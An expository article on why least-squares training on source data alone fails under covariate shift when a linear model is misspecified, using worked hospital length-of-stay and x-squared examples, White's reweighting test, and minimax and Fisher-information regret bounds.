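# Why training only on source data fails when the linear model is wrong, and what minimax objectives guarantee instead

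## Learning from one distribution and predicting on another

In supervised learning, an algorithm called the learner takes examples of inputs paired with outputs and returns a rule for predicting the output from the input. The classical theory assumes that the examples and the new cases come from the same probability distribution. *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (2025) gives the standard result that, under this assumption, a learner that picks the rule with the smallest average error on its examples can also predict well on new cases.

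A predictor is trained on data from a source distribution and then applied to cases from a target distribution. The two distributions often differ, and any difference between them is called distribution shift. One response is to use minimax methods, which give up some average accuracy for a guarantee that covers many possible targets at once.

### A model that moves between hospitals

In an intensive care study, *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) trained models at one hospital, the source, and tested them at another, the target. They used 94,458 patient records from a medical center in Boston and 25,062 from a university hospital in Dresden. One model was logistic regression, the usual linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. They scored each model by how often it ranked a patient who had the outcome above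 one who did not, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. For deaths in intensive care, logistic regression lost 6.1 points from Boston to Dresden and 6.5 points in the other direction. For stays of a week or more, it lost 15 points from Boston to Dresden but only 0.8 from Dresden to Boston.

Data differ between hospitals for ordinary reasons. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, worked with nine intensive care databases from three continents, covering about 400,000 patients. They list differences in recording equipment and software, treatment policy, and which patients and measurements each database includes. One database covers a children's hospital, and another contains only patients with a suspected infection. Among other tasks, they fitted linear models to predict a patient's creatinine (a marker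 of kidney function) a day ahead, at hospitals not included in the training data.

A linear model is a list of weights. *Prognostic value of 48-h reassessment of a laboratory-derived frailty index* prints one in full, for patients with sepsis: 0.018 for each year of age, 0.057 for each point on a scale of organ failure, 0.035 for each unit of lactate in the blood, and so on, plus a constant. The researchers estimated these weights on the Boston data, froze them, and applied them unchanged to patients elsewhere. Their equation ends with a step that turns the sum into a probability. When the output is a quantity, such as a number of days, the sum itself is the prediction:

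f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d

Here x₁ to x_d are the d inputs and the β's are the weights that the learner must choose.

### Risk, regret and the shift in inputs

We can define the remaining terms with a small invented example. Let the single input x be the number of failing organs a patient has, and the output y be the patient's length of stay in days.

| Failing organs (x) | Share of source patients | Share of target patients | Target share ÷ source share | Average stay (days) |
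|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% | 0.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 2 | 10 |

Individual stays have a variance of 1 around these averages at both hospitals. No straight line passes through 3, 3 and 10, so the linear model is wrong, or "misspecified".

Squared loss charges a prediction the square of its miss, (y − f(x))². A forecast of 5 days for a patient who stays 7 costs 4. The risk of a predictor f under a distribution P is its expected loss there:

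R_P(f) = E_P[(y − f(x))²]

The line 2 + 3x, for example, predicts 2, 5 and 8 days, missing the three averages by 1, 2 and 2. Its risk at the source is 0.4×1 + 0.4×4 + 0.2×4, plus 1 for the scatter, for a total of 3.8. The shares are different at the target, so the same misses give a risk of 4.4.

Regret, or excess risk, compares a predictor with the best that its own class could have done in the same place:

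Regret_P(f) = R_P(f) − min over linear g of R_P(g)

The best line for the target patients is 1 + 4x, with a risk of 3.8. The regret of 2 + 3x at the target is therefore 0.6.

Risk and regret are easy to confuse. The 15-point loss between Boston and Dresden compares one model's scores at two hospitals, so it resembles a difference in risk. But the best locally trained model for long stays scored 78.4 in Boston and only 73.7 in Dresden, so Dresden's long stays were apparently harder for any model to predict. Some of the 15 points probably reflect that difficulty, which regret would exclude.

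Source-only training means choosing the weights with the smallest average loss on the n source examples and making no adjustment for the target:

β̂ = the β that minimizes (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f_β(xᵢ))²

The general method is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). With squared loss, it is ordinary least squares, which is also maximum likelihood when the scatter around the line is normal with constant variance. In the example, source-only training on very many patients gives the line 2 + 3x.

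Covariate shift is the mildest kind of distribution shift. The inputs change in frequency, while the output keeps the same distribution given the input:

P_S(x) ≠ P_T(x), but P_S(y | x) = P_T(y | x)

In the example, patients with two failing organs stay ten days on average at either hospital, but the target hospital has more of them. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) assumes only that the average output at each input, the true regression function μ(x), is the same in source and target, not the full distribution of outputs.

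The density ratio measures how far the inputs have moved:

w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x), with C the largest value of w(x)

The fourth column of the table lists the ratios as 0.5, 1 and 2, so the largest, C, is 2. C is never below 1, and it equals 1 only when the two input distributions are the same. If some kind of patient appears at the target but never at the source, C is infinite.

Real hospital data fit covariate shift only in part. Bohlen and colleagues found that heart rate had much the same relation to mortality in Boston and in Dresden, as covariate shift would require. Albumin, a blood protein, had similar distributions at the two sites, but higher albumin predicted lower mortality in the Boston models and higher mortality in the Dresden models. This reversal appeared in the flexible models as well as the linear one, so the straight-line form is probably not the cause. Covariate shift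 is thus a generous idealization, but it matters here because source-only training can fail even when the relation between input and output stays the same.

### Two kinds of error

A line fitted at the source can do badly at the target for two reasons, which respond very differently to more data.

Estimation error comes from the limited sample, since another n patients from the same hospital would have given slightly different weights. In the example, the squared gap between the fitted line and 2 + 3x, averaged over target patients, is about 10/n when n is large, or roughly 0.1 with 100 source patients and 0.001 with 10,000. When the linear model is correct, this is the only avoidable error. Feng and Tian (2024) show in *Lecture 3* of a short course on transfer learning that least squares on source data then has a target error of at most the scatter plus a term of order 1/n.

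Model error is the gap between the true regression function and the line that source-only training would return from unlimited data, so adding source patients doesn't reduce it. In the example, the model error at the target is 3.4. Of this, 2.8 is unavoidable because even the best line for the target misses the true regression function by that much. The other 0.6 is the regret, the extra error from using the line that best fits the source instead of the one that best fits the target.

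The general theory has the same split. Amortila and colleagues bound the target error of ERM by the sum of a statistical term, which falls as 1/n, and a misspecification term, which does not depend on n.

The simplest way to study model error is to assume unlimited source data, as most of the argument below does. The learner then has no estimation error and in effect knows the source distribution exactly. This assumption favors the learner, so if the learner still fails, no amount of additional source data would fix the problem.

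### Two meanings of "minimax"

Minimax means choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. The minimum is over what the chooser controls, and the maximum is over what the chooser does not know. Abraham Wald brought the idea into statistics, and MacTutor's *Abraham Wald* traces the definition of minimax decision rules to a 1939 paper. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) set up the general problem, in which the statistician knows only that the true distribution belongs to a given class, and a minimax solution minimizes the maximum risk over that class. Wald also interpreted the problem as a two-person game in which one side's loss is the other's gain.

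Two literatures have since put different things under the maximum.

In classical statistics the maximum runs over the unknown true parameter, and the minimum over estimators, meaning procedures that turn a sample into a predictor:

min over estimators β̂, max over true parameters β* : expected regret at the target

In the classical sense of "minimax", the source and target distributions of the inputs stay fixed. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) uses the word this way when it proves that source-only maximum likelihood is minimax optimal, up to a constant factor, if the model is correct. *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (2025) also uses "minimax risk" in this sense.

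In robust optimization the maximum runs over target distributions:

min over predictors f, max over targets P in a set 𝒫 : R_P(f)

The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) calls 𝒫 the ambiguity set. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) keeps the same minimum and maximum but replaces risk with regret. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that the shift in this version comes after the decision, so the learner must commit to a predictor before the target is settled.

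The hospital example illustrates the second kind. Suppose the next hospital may have either the source's mix of patients or the target's. The line 2 + 3x has a risk of 3.8 on the source mix and 4.4 on the target mix, so its worst case is 4.4. The line 1 + 4x has these risks reversed, so its worst case is also 4.4. The line 1.6 + 3.5x has a risk of 3.94 on both. No line has a smaller maximum, because this one minimizes the average of the two risks, and a maximum is never below an average. Its risk on the source mix is 0.14 higher than that of 2 + 3x, but it guarantees a risk of at most 3.94 whichever mix the next hospital has.

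A method can be minimax optimal in one sense but not the other. Source-only training is minimax optimal in the theorem of Ge and colleagues, yet in the example its worst case is 4.4 when 3.94 was available. The results differ because the theorem assumes a correct model and concerns regret that shrinks as 1/n, while the maximum over targets does not vanish as data accumulate. From here on, "minimax" refers to the maximum over targets, except where the true parameter is explicitly what varies.

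What a learner can guarantee on the target depends on the data available. Feng and Tian note that with plenty of complete target data, the learner can simply train on the target. With complete source data and only the inputs from the target, the shift is manageable in many cases. With source data alone, they conclude that the shift is not manageable in general.

That last case, where the learner sees only the source, is the subject here. Without any restriction, very little can be guaranteed about the target. If every patient at the next hospital had two failing organs, the line 2 + 3x would have a risk of 5 there, against 1 for a line that predicts ten days, and its regret would be 4 instead of 0.6. Any useful guarantee therefore requires an assumption about the model or the targets. We might assume that the model class contains the true function or comes within a known distance of it, that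 the density ratio stays below some C, or that the target belongs to a set fixed in advance.

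## What it means for a linear model to be wrong

A linear model is wrong when no choice of weights reproduces the true regression function μ(x). Source-only training still returns a line, but that line depends on where the source inputs lie.

### The best linear fit

Write x for the column of inputs with a constant 1 placed first, so that βᵀx includes the intercept. The best linear fit under a distribution P is the β that minimizes E_P[(y − βᵀx)²]. Setting the derivative to zero gives one equation for each weight:

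E_P[x(y − βᵀx)] = 0

Because μ(x) is the average of y at x, E_P[xy] equals E_P[xμ(x)]. Solving for β then gives

β_P = (E_P[xxᵀ])⁻¹ E_P[xμ(x)]

The inverse exists as long as no input is an exact linear combination of the others. With a single input, the slope is the covariance of x and μ(x) divided by the variance of x, and the line passes through the point whose coordinates are the averages of x and μ(x). For the source patients in the hospital example, the covariance is 1.68 and the variance is 0.56, so the slope is 3. For the target patients, the variance is still 0.56, but the covariance is 2.24, so the slope is 4.

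Both expectations in the formula are averages over the inputs, so both depend on P. If μ is linear, with μ(x) = bᵀx, their dependence on P cancels and β_P = b for every P. Conversely, suppose a single β were the best fit under every P. The first entry of x is 1, so the first equation requires the average of μ(x) − βᵀx to be zero under every P. Moving probability toward any one input would change that average unless the gap at that input were zero, so μ(x) must equal βᵀx everywhere. *Models as Approximations I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) states as a proposition that, among distributions with the same μ, the best linear fit depends on the input distribution if and only if μ is nonlinear.

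The sequel, *Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016), turns the proposition into a definition. A fitted quantity, such as a slope, is well-specified if its value does not depend on the distribution of the inputs. Under this definition, misspecification and sensitivity to covariate shift are the same thing.

### A curve and two lines

Suppose the true output is exactly x² and the source inputs are uniform on [0, 1]. The averages of x, x² and x³ are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The variance of x is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, and its covariance with x² is 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12, so the slope is 1. The intercept is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. The best line for the source is therefore x − 1/6, which is below the curve at both ends and above it in the middle. Its mean squared error is 1/180, or about 0.0056.

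Now let the target inputs be uniform on [0.9, 1]. The source line is too low throughout this interval, by 0.077 at the left end and 0.167 at the right, and its mean squared error rises to about 0.0151. Another line fits the curve almost perfectly here, because the curve is almost straight on this interval.

| Line | Error on [0, 1] | Error on [0.9, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| x − 1/6, best for the source | 0.0056 | 0.0151 |
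| 1.9x − 0.9017, best for the target | 0.154 | 0.0000006 |

More source data would only bring the learner closer to x − 1/6. The target's line does not fit x² well everywhere either, since its error on the source is about 28 times that of x − 1/6.

For inputs uniform on an interval of width w, the best linear fit to x² has a mean squared error of w⁴/180, so making the interval one tenth as wide cuts the error by a factor of ten thousand. Buja and colleagues point out that a model is therefore more likely to appear correct over a narrow range of inputs. A hospital whose patients are much alike could check its linear model carefully, find nothing wrong, and still pass on a model that fails for a more varied population.

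Changing the spread of the inputs can change the best-fitting line even when their mean stays the same. In an exercise in *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), the true function is x³ and the inputs are standard normal, so the best line is 3x. If the standard deviation were halved, the best line would be 0.75x.

However, some shifts leave the best line unchanged. When the true function is x², the best line depends only on the averages of x, x² and x³, so it would stay at x − 1/6 for any target that matched the source in those three averages. Accordingly, Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024), in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*, say only that the best source and target fits *may* differ when the model is wrong.

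The dependence is harder to see with many inputs. Two populations can have the same average and spread for each input but differ in the inputs' joint distribution. Buja and colleagues consider the effect on the weights virtually impossible to diagnose if studies report only these per-input summaries. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) calls it "perilous under misspecification" to ignore the distribution of the inputs.

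### White's result and his test

The econometrician Halbert White developed much of this theory in a series of papers in the early 1980s. Buja and colleagues trace the dependence of linear least squares on its inputs to a 1980 paper. White's 1981 paper, *Consequences and Detection of Misspecified Nonlinear Regression Models*, covered nonlinear regression. Müller writes in *Weighted least squares estimators in possibly misspecified nonlinear regression* that White showed least squares converges to the parameter with the smallest mean squared prediction error, even if the model is wrong.

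White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, asked the same question about maximum likelihood: does the estimate still converge to some limit, and does that limit mean anything? White credits Robert Berk and Peter Huber with the first work on convergence. The limit is the parameter whose distribution is closest to the true one in Kullback–Leibler distance, which for a regression model is

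E_P[log p(y | x) − log p_β(y | x)]

The true density of the output given the input is p, and the model's is p_β. If the model is correct, the distance is zero at the true parameter, whatever the distribution of the inputs. If the model is wrong, the minimizing β depends on how the average weights the inputs, and source-only training averages over the source inputs. For a linear model with normally distributed errors of constant variance, the minimizer is the best linear fit β_P. White also showed that the standard significance tests are invalid when the model is misspecified, and supplied replacements.

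The same dependence on inputs provides a test. Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014), in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, describe White's 1981 version as detecting misspecification by creating an artificial covariate shift. The analyst first fits the model by ordinary least squares, and then fits it again with fixed weights on the examples:

β̂_w = the β that minimizes Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − f_β(xᵢ))²

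If the linear model is correct, the weighted and unweighted fits converge to the same parameter, so a difference too large to be sampling error is evidence that the model is wrong. In the x² example, weighting each source example by 2x changes the best line from x − 1/6 to 1.2x − 0.3.

The weights affect how easily the test detects misspecification. According to the lecture notes *Additional Topics on Linear Regression*, White suggested putting weight where the linear approximation is bad. The analyst predicts the squared residuals from the inputs, their squares and their cross-products, and uses the predictions as weights. For x² on [0, 1], these weights raise the intercept from −0.167 to −0.119 but leave the slope at exactly 1, so an analyst who compared only the slopes would miss the misspecification.

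Buja and colleagues turn the idea into a diagnostic plot. They refit the model many times, each time giving most weight to examples near a different value of one input, and plot that input's coefficient. They apply this to counts of homeless people in 505 Los Angeles census tracts. In the ordinary fit, the percentage of minority residents has a coefficient of 0.12 with a standard error of about 0.17, so it appears to have no effect. The reweighted fits suggest a negative association in tracts with a low percentage and a positive one in tracts with a high percentage. The coefficient from the ordinary fit would therefore be a poor guide to a target city made up mostly of either kind of tract.

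Reweighting changes how much each source input counts, but it cannot add inputs that the source lacks. If the source covers only [0.9, 1], the linear fit to x² barely changes under any weights, and ordinary noise in the data would hide the change. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a linear model will fit a target with a wider range.

### How wrong, and where

A wrong model can be harmless, depending on how large its errors are and where they occur. Wen and colleagues illustrate this with three cases, all with inputs between −1.5 and 2.5.

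The harmful example is the cubic x³ − x + 1, used in one of the experiments. No line follows this curve across the whole interval, although some line fits it reasonably well between −0.5 and 0.5. The best line has a slope of 2.15 if the inputs are uniform over the full interval, but −0.85 if they are uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. A learner trained on the full interval would therefore get the sign of the slope wrong for a target in that smaller range.

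A gently bent curve is much less of a problem, because some line stays within a small distance ε of it throughout the interval. Apart from scatter, that line's squared error is therefore at most ε² on any target in the interval.

In the remaining case, the true relationship is exactly linear except at x = 0, where the output is far off the line. Wen and colleagues give the example of a cancer patient whose tumor disappeared on its own. The line that fits the other points is still a very good predictor unless the target distribution puts most of its probability on x = 0.

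The single-point case shows how far two measures of model error can disagree. The average measure is the smallest mean squared gap that any line achieves under a given distribution:

min over linear f of E_P[(μ(x) − f(x))²]

The uniform model error uses the largest gap instead, and involves no distribution at all:

ε = min over linear f of max over x of |μ(x) − f(x)|

Suppose the odd output at x = 0 lies a distance h from the line. If the source inputs have a continuous distribution, the average error is zero, since a single point has probability zero. The uniform error is h/2, because the best line passes halfway between the odd point and its neighbors. The model is therefore correct by the average measure, even though its uniform error may be large. The average measure is more appropriate here if the bound C on the density ratio is finite, because inputs with probability zero at the source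 then also have probability zero at the target.

In general, though, a small average error on the source guarantees little about the target. The only model known to have that error may make all its errors where the target inputs lie, and the model class may contain nothing better. Amortila and colleagues therefore assume a bound ε on the uniform error, so at least one model in the class does well on both source and target. Source-only training may not find that model. For x² on [0, 1], the line x − 1/8 has a maximum error of ε = 0.125, but the source-trained line x − 1/6 is off by 0.167 at the ends. The damage from such a mismatch can grow with the density ratio.

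Wen and colleagues also checked how much misspecification matters in ten real datasets. For each, they compared an ordinary linear fit with one trained against the worst reweighting of the data from a limited set. If the ordinary fit has a clearly higher worst-case loss, no single linear model is best under all those reweightings. The difference was statistically significant for the data on liver disorders and on car fuel consumption, but not for the other eight datasets, including one with survival times for 1,523 cancer patients. These results depend on how much reweighting is allowed. The researchers expect every dataset to fail this test under a strong enough reweighting, since no model is exactly correct on real data.

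When they replaced the linear model with a more flexible one, the significant differences disappeared. This fits Ge and colleagues' argument that large modern models are expressive enough to be approximately well-specified. The argument is much weaker for a linear model with a few dozen inputs.

### Problems that look like a wrong function class

A poor prediction at the target can have other causes, and they call for different remedies. *Linear Model and Extensions* gives an identity that helps to separate them:

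y = βᵀx + [μ(x) − βᵀx] + [y − μ(x)]

The first bracket is the approximation error of the line, and the second is scatter. For the best linear fit, the mean squared residual is the sum of the mean squares of the two brackets. A large mean squared residual could therefore come from either a wrong linear model or a correct model of a noisy outcome.

A wrong model adds to estimation error, which comes from having limited data and shrinks as the sample grows. Buja and colleagues show that when the inputs are random and the true function is nonlinear, the fitted line varies from sample to sample even if the outputs have no noise. For x² on [0, 1], the fitted slope varies around 1 with a standard deviation of roughly 0.03 for 100 examples and 0.003 for 10,000.

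The best lines at two hospitals can differ either because the relation between input and output changed or because the function class is wrong. Buja and colleagues warn that two studies with the same variables and the same model may find different slopes without contradicting each other, if the truth is nonlinear and their inputs are concentrated in different places. To tell the two explanations apart, an analyst has to compare outcomes for patients with the same inputs at both hospitals. Adding a squared term would completely fix the x² example, but no function of x learned at the source can account for a relation that changes at the target.

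An omitted cause can lead to either problem. Müller treats it as misspecification, where the true regression function depends on a further variable z that the model leaves out. Suppose a patient's average stay is 2 + x + 3z days, where x is again the number of failing organs and z is 1 for emergency admissions and 0 otherwise. A model that uses only x has to predict the average over z at each x. If no patients with zero or one failing organ are emergency admissions, but all patients with two are, the average stays are 2, 3 and 7 days. No line passes through all three points, so the function class is wrong.

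If the shares of emergencies are instead 0%, 50% and 100%, the averages are 2, 4.5 and 7, and the line 2 + 2.5x fits them exactly. But at a target hospital where half of the patients are emergencies at every x, the correct line is 3.5 + x. The relation between x and the average output is linear at both hospitals, but the source line fails at the target because the relation has changed. The covariate shift assumption rules out such a change, but it allows the relation to be nonlinear.

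### The other use of "misspecification"

In robust optimization, "the model" can mean the probability distribution that the decision-maker assumes, such as the source distribution, and it is misspecified if future cases come from a different one. The rest of this discussion follows regression theory, where a misspecified model is one whose function class is wrong.

Either the function class or the assumed input distribution can be wrong on its own. If the true function is linear and the inputs shift from [0, 1] to [0.9, 1], only the assumed distribution is wrong, and unlimited source data still lead to the correct line. If the true function is x² and the inputs stay uniform on [0, 1], only the function class is wrong, and x − 1/6 is still the best line. Under covariate shift with unlimited source data, source-only training has positive regret only when both are wrong.

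## When training on the source alone is enough

If the linear model is correct, a shift in the input distribution does not change the best weights. Training on source data alone can then find them, provided the source inputs vary in every direction that the target inputs do.

### One set of weights for every input

Suppose that μ(x) = β*ᵀx at every input, and that the same relation holds at the source and the target. The regret of any other β at the target is then

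Regret_T(β) = (β − β*)ᵀ E_T[xxᵀ] (β − β*)

and its regret at the source is the same expression with E_S in place of E_T. Both are zero at β*. With unlimited data, source-only training returns a β with no source regret, so it can go wrong only if some β other than β* also has none.

This happens when the source inputs never vary in some direction. Suppose every emergency patient at the source hospital arrives by ambulance, and no other patient does. The predictors 2 + 3·(emergency) and 2 + 3·(ambulance) agree on every source patient, so no amount of source data can distinguish them. At another hospital, they differ by three days for emergency patients who arrive on foot. The source must therefore cover the directions in which the target inputs vary. This is a much weaker requirement than covering the target inputs themselves, since two distinct values of a single input determine a line.

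With that coverage, reweighting the source data doesn't change the ideal answer, which is the fact that White's test relies on.

Wen and colleagues describe the situation as a game. A learner picks a model θ, and an adversary picks a reweighting w(x) of the source data. They call θ* a pointwise dominator if no other model in the class has a smaller expected loss at any input:

E[ℓ(f_θ*(x), y) | x] ≤ E[ℓ(f_θ′(x), y) | x] for every x and every θ′

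Here ℓ is the loss. The true parameter of a correct model is always a pointwise dominator under log loss, and β* is one under squared loss. The converse can fail when the class is very limited. If it contains only one model, that model is a pointwise dominator however bad it is. The converse holds for straight lines with squared loss, because at any input some line passes through the average output μ(x), so a dominator has to match μ(x) everywhere.

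A dominant strategy only has to win on average, and only against the reweightings available to the adversary:

E_S[w(x) ℓ(f_θ†(x), y)] ≤ E_S[w(x) ℓ(f_θ′(x), y)] for every θ′ and every allowed w

Wen and colleagues show in Theorem 3 that a pointwise dominator is also a dominant strategy against any bounded set of reweightings. This follows from multiplying the pointwise inequality by the nonnegative weight w(x) and averaging over the source. However, a dominant strategy need not be a pointwise dominator. When the true function is x² on [0, 1] and the adversary must preserve the averages of x, x² and x³, the line x − 1/6 is a dominant strategy. It is not a pointwise dominator, because other lines are closer to the curve at x = 0.

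By Theorem 4, if any dominant strategy exists, the unweighted fit to the source data is one too. The theorem requires the reweightings to be linear in the adversary's parameters and the constant reweighting w = 1 to be in the interior of the adversary's set. Suppose θ† is a dominant strategy. At w = 1, it has the same loss as the unweighted fit, since both minimize the unweighted loss. Under any other allowed reweighting, the unweighted fit does at least as badly as θ†. The difference between their losses is linear in the adversary's parameters, so if it were zero at an interior point and positive on one side, it would be negative on the other, which contradicts the dominance of θ†. The difference must therefore be zero throughout the set, so the unweighted fit is also dominant.

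If one model suits all the possible targets, source-only training with enough data will find a model just as good. Wen and colleagues call the strongest form of this condition, pointwise domination, "almost never true on real data", so they settle for dominance over a limited set of shifts.

### What the shift costs in data

A finite source sample gives only an estimate of β*, and the shift affects how much the errors in that estimate matter. Ge and colleagues measure the effect with two Fisher information matrices:

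I_S = E_S[∇²ℓ(x, y, β*)] and I_T = E_T[∇²ℓ(x, y, β*)]

Here ℓ is the negative log-likelihood, and ∇² takes its second derivatives with respect to β. If the average source loss rises steeply as β moves away from β* in some direction, the source data determine β well in that direction. The covariance matrix of the estimate is roughly I_S⁻¹/n. I_T converts an error in β into regret at the target. For linear regression with a noise variance of 1, I_S and I_T are E_S[xxᵀ] and E_T[xxᵀ].

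Their upper bound combines the two. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, once n passes a certain threshold, source-only maximum likelihood satisfies

Regret_T(β̂) ≤ c · Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) · log(d/δ) / n

where c is a constant, d is the number of parameters, and Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the source and target are the same, the trace equals d. Dividing the trace by d therefore tells us how many times as much source data the shift requires.

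If we change the average stays in the hospital example from 3, 3 and 10 days to 3, 6 and 9, the line 3 + 3x is correct and the model is well-specified. The trace is then 2.29, compared with 2 when there is no shift, so the shift requires about 14% more data. In squared loss, the expected regret at the target is about 2.29/n. Full reweighting by the density ratios 0.5, 1 and 2 would raise it to 2.5/n, because the fit would effectively use fewer patients. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, prove a general version of this result. They consider fits that weight each source example by its density ratio raised to a power between 0 (ordinary least squares) and 1 (full reweighting). When the linear model is correct and the noise has the same variance at every input, ordinary least squares has the smallest expected target error of all these fits and all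 averages of them. If the noise variance differed across inputs, the best weights would depend on the noise but still not on the target.

Ge and colleagues work out a case with normally distributed inputs. The source inputs have mean zero and variance 1 in each of d directions, the target inputs have mean vector α and variance σ² in each direction, and the noise variance is 1. The source matrix is then the identity, the target matrix is ααᵀ + σ²I, and

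Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) = ‖α‖² + σ²d

The table applies this to ten inputs and 10,000 source examples, with regret in squared loss.

| Target inputs | ‖α‖² | σ² | Trace | Approximate regret | Largest density ratio C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as source | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0.0010 | 1 |
| Mean moved by 3 | 9 | 1 | 19 | 0.0019 | infinite |
| Mean moved by 10 | 100 | 1 | 110 | 0.0110 | infinite |
| Twice the spread | 0 | 4 | 40 | 0.0040 | infinite |
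| Half the spread | 0 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.00025 | 1,024 |

The last two columns have little to do with each other. Halving the spread of the target raises C from 1 to 1,024, yet the regret falls to a quarter of its value because the target inputs now lie where the fitted plane is most accurate. Moving the mean makes C infinite but leaves the regret finite, so the theorem needs no bound on the density ratio. A finite C does bound the regret, since the trace is at most C·d, but the bound can be very loose. In the last row it is 10,240, while the trace is 2.5.

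Extrapolation can still require many more examples. Suppose the truth is a straight line, the source inputs are uniform on [0.9, 1] and the target inputs are uniform on [0, 1], so nine tenths of the target distribution lies where there are no source data. The trace is 344, compared with 2 for no shift, so the learner needs 172 times as many examples for the same regret, but the regret still falls as 1/n. The threshold on n can rise too. In the normal example it is proportional to d(1 + (‖α‖²d + σ²d)/(‖α‖² + σ²d))², up to a logarithmic factor. With ten inputs, this expression is 40 without a shift and about 1,040 when the mean moves by 10.

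Ge and colleagues' logistic regression example shows that a shift can increase the amount of data needed even when it is in a direction that has no effect on the outcome. The target inputs move a distance r at right angles to β*, and the trace is of order d + r². The true weight in that direction is zero, but the learner still has to estimate it, and the shift multiplies the error in that estimate.

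The lower bound applies to every method, including those that use the target inputs. For any estimator and large enough n, the expected regret is at least Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(50n) for some true parameter in a small ball. Hidetoshi Shimodaira showed in 2000 that maximum likelihood is the best of the weighted likelihood estimators as n grows. Ge and colleagues extend the comparison to all estimators and to finite samples, but their constant is loose. The expected regret of maximum likelihood is about Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(2n) for large n, so the theorem does not rule out a method with 1/25 of that regret.

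*Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* gives a lower bound for estimators that know the second-moment matrices of the source and target inputs, I_S and I_T. As the number of source samples n grows with the number of input variables fixed, the bound approaches the noise variance times Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, which least squares attains. With enough data and a correct linear model, knowing the target's second moments therefore gives essentially no advantage.

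### Whether large models meet the conditions

Correct models are rare, so the practical importance of these theorems depends on how nearly correct a model has to be. Ge and colleagues motivate their work by claiming that large modern models are approximately well-specified, but they do not measure this. Their theorems assume an exactly correct model, and they also show that source-only maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong answer when the model is misspecified.

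An approximately correct model may be good enough for a small sample but not for a large one. For the line fitted to x² on [0, 1] and used on [0.9, 1], with an output noise variance of 1, the estimation error at the target is about 3.4/n, while the regret from the wrong model stays at 0.015. With 50 examples, the estimation error is much larger than the regret, so the well-specified theory is a fair guide. The two are equal at about 230 examples, and beyond that more source data bring little improvement.

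Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) agree in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* that greater flexibility reduces model error, but they point out that most results in favor of source-only training with flexible models assume that the class contains the true function. They analyze kernel ridge regression, which fits a function from a large class, usually of smooth functions, and adds a penalty of λ times the square of the function's norm, a measure of its roughness. If the true function lies outside the class, the unweighted fit converges to the best approximation under the source inputs, just as a linear fit does. The true function could easily lie outside the class in a hospital. If doctors start a treatment at a fixed lactate level, the average stay may jump there, and a continuous function can't match that jump exactly. A very flexible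 class may come close enough for the difference to be negligible, but that has to be checked for each problem.

Flexibility also makes the other condition, that the source covers what matters, harder to meet. A line learned on [0.9, 1] extends to [0, 1] because two weights determine it everywhere. A nonparametric method assumes little more than smoothness. *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (2025) explains that source data then help to estimate the function at a target point only if some source inputs lie close to that point. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) derives error rates that depend on the source and target through a "transfer function" for the pair. A larger model class is more likely to contain the truth, but the source data may no longer identify which member is true.

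Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*. Three of them had also proved the 2023 theorems, which assumed a unique best fit on the source. The group trained an image generator on circles with three two-valued attributes: background color, circle color and size. The 200,000 training images covered four of the eight combinations, and the generator also produced accurate images of the other four. In a simplified version, a small neural network trained to copy its three input numbers at four corners of a cube also copied them correctly at the four unseen corners.

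Other networks fitted the same four corners but gave wrong outputs at the rest. Ge, Wang and colleagues produced them deliberately by adding altered examples from the unseen corners, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training tends to find such networks. These networks consistently had larger weights than the one that generalized, which motivates a penalty on complexity. If the true model is simpler, by at least a fixed margin, than every other model that fits the source equally well, penalized maximum likelihood again has a target regret of order 1/n, up to a logarithmic factor. The bound gains a term that grows as the margin shrinks, and the bound reduces to the 2023 result when the best source fit is unique. The new assumption is strong, though, because one cannot confirm from source data that the simplest fit is the true one.

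### When a correct class still needs tuning

Plain source-only fitting can be far from optimal even if a flexible class contains the truth. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (Ma, Pathak and Wainwright, 2022) proves this for kernel classes. In its setting, the true function has norm 1, and the learner minimizes the average source loss over all functions with norm at most 1. This method has the best possible error rate without covariate shift. With covariate shift, the paper constructs cases, for C between about (log n)² and n^(2/3), in which the method's target error is at least of order C³/n². The best achievable error for the same kind of class is of order (C/n)^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. If C grows as n^(2/3), the method's worst-case error never falls to zero, while the best achievable error shrinks as n^(−2/9).

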